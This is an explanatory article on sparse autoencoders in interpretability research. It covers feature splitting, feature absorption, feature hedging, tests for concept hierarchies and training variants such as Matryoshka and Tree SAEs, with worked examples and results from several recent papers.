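The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each latent therefore has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and decoder weights, which are the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. An SAE usually has far more latents than the layer has units.

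Training lowers the sum of two costs:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many latents fire at once. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy $x$ perfectly with latents as mixed as the original units. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input. Neither version's training objective measures whether a latent matches a feature that the network itself uses.

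### Why a narrower latent may not be a feature of the model

A small SAE might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. No general punctuation latent remains, although that may be the category the model uses.

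Some narrow latents are real features that the smaller SAE had no room for, while others result from the sparsity penalty. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) use the example of a red triangle in *Tree SAE*. If a network has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a red triangle activates two latents. An SAE with a spare latent can assign it the sum of the two directions and represent every red triangle with one active latent. That latent would be specific and easy to describe, even if the network never treats red triangles as a category.

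### The golden retriever calculation

The same saving is available whenever one feature implies another. Suppose 20 percent of inputs show dogs and 2 percent show golden retrievers. The network has a direction $d$ for dogs and a perpendicular direction $r$ for golden retrievers, both of length 1. A retriever's activation is $d + r$, any other dog's is $d$, and everything else is zero. An SAE with two latents can represent this perfectly in two ways:

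| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Dog latent fires on | all dogs (20%) | all dogs except retrievers (18%) |
| Retriever latent fires on | retrievers (2%) | retrievers (2%) |
| Direction of the dog latent | $d$ | $d$ |
| Direction of the retriever latent | $r$ | $d + r$ |
| Reconstruction of a retriever | $d + r$ | $d + r$ |
| Active latents per input | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The absorbing version is sparser at the same reconstruction error. The penalty above adds up activations rather than counting active latents, but it is also lower for the absorbing version. If every decoder direction has length 1, the absorbing retriever latent needs an activation of $\sqrt2$, and the total is $0.18 + 0.02\sqrt2$, or about 0.208, compared with 0.22 without absorption.

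The dog latent has now lost 10 percent of its recall, while its precision is still perfect, an effect called feature absorption. A researcher who looks at the images that activate the latent most strongly will see only dogs and can't tell from them that retrievers are missing.

For the dog latent to be inactive on retrievers, its encoder weights must be $d - r$, which give 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a retriever. Its decoder direction is still $d$. Such a mismatch between encoder and decoder can be a sign of absorption, but it can also have other causes.

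Absorption can split a broad latent completely into specific ones. Suppose the dogs belong to ten equally common breeds and the SAE has a latent for each. With separate dog and breed latents, an average of 0.40 latents are active per input. Letting every breed latent carry $d$ lowers this to 0.20, and the dog latent never fires. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a pair of latents that both the penalty and TopK favour this outcome over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good.

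Trained SAEs behave as the arithmetic predicts. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations from four perpendicular features, one active in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features could occur only alongside the common one, its latent absorbed the common direction, and the two independent rare features were unaffected. A blog post, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, adds that absorption can occur even if the rare feature sometimes appears alone, depending on the strength of the penalty. It also reports that forcing the encoder and decoder to share their weights removes absorption in toy models. This makes sense because the absorbing dog latent needs $d - r$ in the encoder and $d$ in the decoder.

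### A latent for words that start with S, except "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models using an easily checked property, the first letter of a token. They trained linear probes for the 26 letters on activations of the language model Gemma-2 2B. They then used public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and, for each letter, selected the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's.

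One latent looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. The latent that fired instead responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but the latent fired about five times as strongly on that token, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

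Ablation confirmed that the model relied on the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent's direction. Switching off this latent affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

They counted a token as absorbed if the letter's main latents were all inactive, the probe identified the letter correctly, and a single other latent, slightly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per input. No latent did as well as the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision and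 high recall in SAEs with many.

The count is probably too low, because it misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't cover the last layers, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text. However, spelling is an extreme case. Thousands of tokens start with S, and each could have its own narrow feature that implies the broad one, so the rate for letters may not hold for concepts such as dogs or punctuation.

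Feature splitting causes researchers fewer problems than feature absorption. In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for its capital and lower-case forms. A researcher can find both and add them together, and may even prefer to have them separate. Absorption is harder to notice because the researcher sees a single latent that seems complete but isn't.

### What happens when the autoencoder is too small

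A smaller SAE has fewer narrow latents to absorb broad features, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features.

Suppose the SAE in the retriever example has only one latent. If its direction is exactly $d$, the SAE reconstructs other dogs perfectly but misses the $r$ part of every retriever, and the average squared error is 0.02. Tilting the direction slightly towards $r$ makes the reconstruction of retrievers better and that of other dogs a little worse. The best direction is proportional to $d + 0.11\,r$, which lowers the error to 0.0178. The dog latent therefore contains some retriever, much as the Labrador direction found by subtracting averages contained some dog. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before.

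| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Latents for dog and retriever | both | only dog |
| Effect on the dog latent | silent on retrievers | direction includes some retriever |
| Kind of relation needed | one feature implies the other | any correlation |
| Becomes worse with | more latents | fewer latents |

The correlation can also be negative. If one feature makes another less likely, the latent for the first feature picks up a negative amount of the second.

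To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along those of the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. Hedging was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

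### Seven tests for a hierarchy

An SAE that handled broad and specific concepts well would have a dog latent and a retriever latent that fire together on retrievers. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, turned this idea into seven requirements for a broad "parent" latent and its narrower "children":

| Requirement | In the dog example |
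|---|---|
| Interpretability | each latent stands for something a person can recognise |
| Abstractness | the retriever latent is more specific than the dog latent |
| Sibling similarity | the breed latents respond to similar images |
| Activation implication | when the retriever latent fires, so does the dog latent |
| Activation dominance | the dog latent usually fires at least as strongly |
| Frequent refinement | when the dog latent fires, a breed latent often does too |
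| Conditional correlation | the dog latent fires more strongly when its breed latents do |

To compare how specific two latents are, they needed a measure that works without labels. They used the monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, with more weight on the images that activate it strongly:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,\text{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

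Here $\tilde a_i$ is the latent's activation for image $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $e_i$ is the list of numbers that an image network produces for that image. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. A parent and child pass the abstractness test if the child has the higher score.

A low score can mean that a latent is broad or that it is mixed. Suppose two pictures of the same class have a similarity of 0.9, two pictures of different dog breeds 0.6, and a dog and a car 0.2. A latent that responds equally to a hundred dog breeds scores about 0.60, because nearly all pairs show different breeds. A latent that responds equally to beagles and one class of car scores 0.55, because half the pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and half 0.2. The scores are close, although only the first latent represents a coherent category.

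Grandien and colleagues checked the measure on the ImageNet hierarchy, where the narrower class had the higher score in 94 percent of pairs. This result supports using the measure to compare coherent categories. The check doesn't test the ambiguity, because ImageNet has no class that combines unrelated things such as beagles and cars.

### Mostly two levels

The researchers compared six types of SAE, most with 6,144 latents. One was an ordinary TopK SAE. Two were Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the activations at several levels of detail, one by nesting the number of latents available and the other by nesting the number allowed to fire. EWG-SAE penalises different groups of latents by different amounts. A matching-pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained. H-SAE has a fixed tree of 361 parents with 16 children each.

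They trained all six on the activations that CLIP, DINOv2 and the newer multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B produce for photographs. Except in H-SAE, whose tree is given, they linked two latents if the parent was active for at least 90 percent of the child's activity, then removed links that looked like noise. The averages for CLIP over three training runs were:

| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
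|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many latents below the second level. Even in that SAE, most of the difference in specificity occurred between the first two levels. About 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that fired on largely the same images, with an intersection over union above 0.5, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

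If a retriever latent has completely absorbed the dog direction, it never fires together with the dog latent, so the pair is left out of the hierarchy and this absorption is missing from the results. Many of the remaining groups had a milder problem, which the researchers call soft absorption, where the parent latent became weaker as its children became stronger. Parent and child strengths were positively related on average for every type of SAE, but every type also had a substantial number of groups where the relation was negative. An SAE can therefore have a dog latent that fires on every dog but understates how strongly the network represents "dog" in a clear picture of a retriever.

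The ordinary TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so its latents could be arranged sensibly, but its broad latents rarely fired together with their children. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes had mostly broad latents. H-SAE satisfied the rules about firing together by design, but its children nearly always had lower monosemanticity scores than their parents. The test counts a lower score as more abstract, but a latent can also score low because it has no clear theme, and the images showed that this was true of many of the children. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no consistent subject.

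Results were similar for all three image networks, so the researchers blame the training of SAEs more than the networks for the weak hierarchies.

Whether some of these groupings are coherent depends on what counts as one thing. One parent latent, from an SAE trained on CLIP, covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different but all go with the word "pool", and CLIP learned from captions. The latent is broad with coherent children if judged by name, but mixed if judged by appearance. Another parent grouped many kinds of bird with angels, probably because of their wings. A third responded mainly to birds against an open sky and had children for the moon and for plants, apparently only because these things occur together.

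### Three ways to keep the broad latent

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in the nested-dictionary form in 2025, add up the loss for several nested sets of latents:

$$\sum_{m} \left( \|x-\hat x_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. If the smallest set contains the dog latent but not the retriever latent, silence on retrievers is costly. The squared error of that set is 0.04 if the dog latent skips retrievers and 0.02 if it doesn't. But the smallest set is in effect a very small SAE, so it hedges. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the two faults can partly cancel, since hedging adds some retriever to the dog latent's encoder weights and absorption subtracts some. Giving the smaller sets less weight in the loss improved several test results for Gemma-2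 2B, though no single weighting can suit every feature.

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. In a Tree SAE, a latent below the top level may have a parent, and if it does, it can fire only when the parent fires. A retriever latent whose parent is the dog latent therefore can't fire in its place. Training also requires each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the activations, and it periodically moves unused children to other parents.

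They argue that two latents are not necessarily parent and child just because they fire together. One latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words was wrongly counted as its child. Another latent fired on 20 percent of all tokens, for no clear reason, and was counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. The researchers therefore also require the decoder directions of both latents to point towards the child's concept, as estimated by a probe. The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues built from joint firing could contain similar false pairs, although removing latents with too many children should exclude the worst cases.

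The consistency regularisation of Jin and colleagues changes the penalty. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction and penalises the pair by

$$\rho^2 \left( \|z_1\| + \|z_2\| \right)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative, and $\|z\|$ is the square root of a latent's summed squared activations over a batch of inputs. In a batch of 100 inputs from the retriever example, separate latents have perpendicular directions, so $\rho$ and the penalty are zero. With absorption, $\rho^2$ is 0.5 and the norms are $\sqrt{18}$ and 2, which gives a penalty of about 3.1. Absorption still saves on the ordinary sparsity penalty, but now it costs something too.

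| Method | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | much lower than TopK | worse in Jin and colleagues' tests | hedging in the smaller sets |
| Tree SAE | about as low as Matryoshka | better than TopK and Matryoshka | many latents never fire |
| Consistency regularisation | lower than ordinary SAEs, higher than Matryoshka | unchanged | may merge distinct features with similar directions |

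The Tree SAE results come from GPT-2 small and the consistency regularisation results mainly from Gemma-2 2B, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Less absorption also doesn't guarantee latents that are better at changing one attribute without affecting others. On a test of this using attributes of cities, SAEs with consistency regularisation did about as well as those without it, but they did better than ordinary SAEs at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

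### When the specific latents disappear instead

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which narrow concepts such as apple, banana and pear lose their own latents and collapse into one shared direction for fruit.

They ask when this is cheaper. Let each child's direction be $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is the child's own direction and $\alpha$ is the size of the difference between children. Suppose $k$ children are active in the same input, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. With one latent per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. With only the parent latent, the cost is $\lambda$ for firing plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$ for the missing differences. The parent alone is cheaper when

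$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.28 with ten. With only one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. The collapse therefore matters for a text that lists several fruits, but not for a photograph of a single retriever. The formula compares only these two arrangements and does not cover an SAE that keeps the parent and some of the children.

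In artificial data, 12 of 16 trained groups of SAEs switched between broad and specific latents close to the predicted point, and the exceptions kept both kinds. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is less clear. The researchers first preregistered a test based on which latent fired most strongly for each word. It gave a correlation of +0.41 where the theory predicted a negative one, mostly because the categories differed in size. They then developed a measure that compares decoder directions with the directions for a category and its members, and fixed it before testing new categories. This measure gave the predicted negative correlations, −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, and random groupings of words did not reproduce them. However, adding the category direction to the model's activations had the same effect on its output as adding a member direction, so the experiment does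 not show which level the model uses.

### Is there a right size?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that SAEs do not find a network's "canonical" units, meaning basic components that one can understand individually and that together explain what the network does. If they did, a larger SAE should only add units that a smaller one had missed. But larger SAEs also replace old latents through splitting. The paper also found latents in larger SAEs that combined several latents of a smaller one, so larger SAEs do more than divide broad concepts into parts.

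The paper then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE could often write one latent as a combination of a few simpler ones. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This shows that the latent is not a basic component, but the network may still have an Einstein feature. A latent that had absorbed broader features would break down in the same way, and "starts with E" looks like one of those features.

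One reply is that the right units exist but SAEs find them poorly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites the argument that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition. It presents its negative result as a measure of how far SAEs fall short of that recovery, not as proof that recovery is impossible.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a reason to doubt that more latents alone would close the gap. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and prove that latents with a ReLU cannot pick out exactly that set by firing together if the activations of some other input lie between those of the set's members. For example, if a Labrador's activations lie between those of two golden retrievers, no number of such latents firing together can separate golden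 retrievers exactly from other dogs.

In the retriever example, the network represents both dogs and retrievers, and both solutions have two latents. The absorbing solution is wrong because its dog latent misses some dogs, which suggests that size is the wrong thing to argue about. This flaw can't be detected from the reconstruction error, which is the same for both solutions, and other common tests may miss it too. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Changing the model's activations along the broad direction and along the narrow one, and seeing which of its answers depend on each, would give better evidence.
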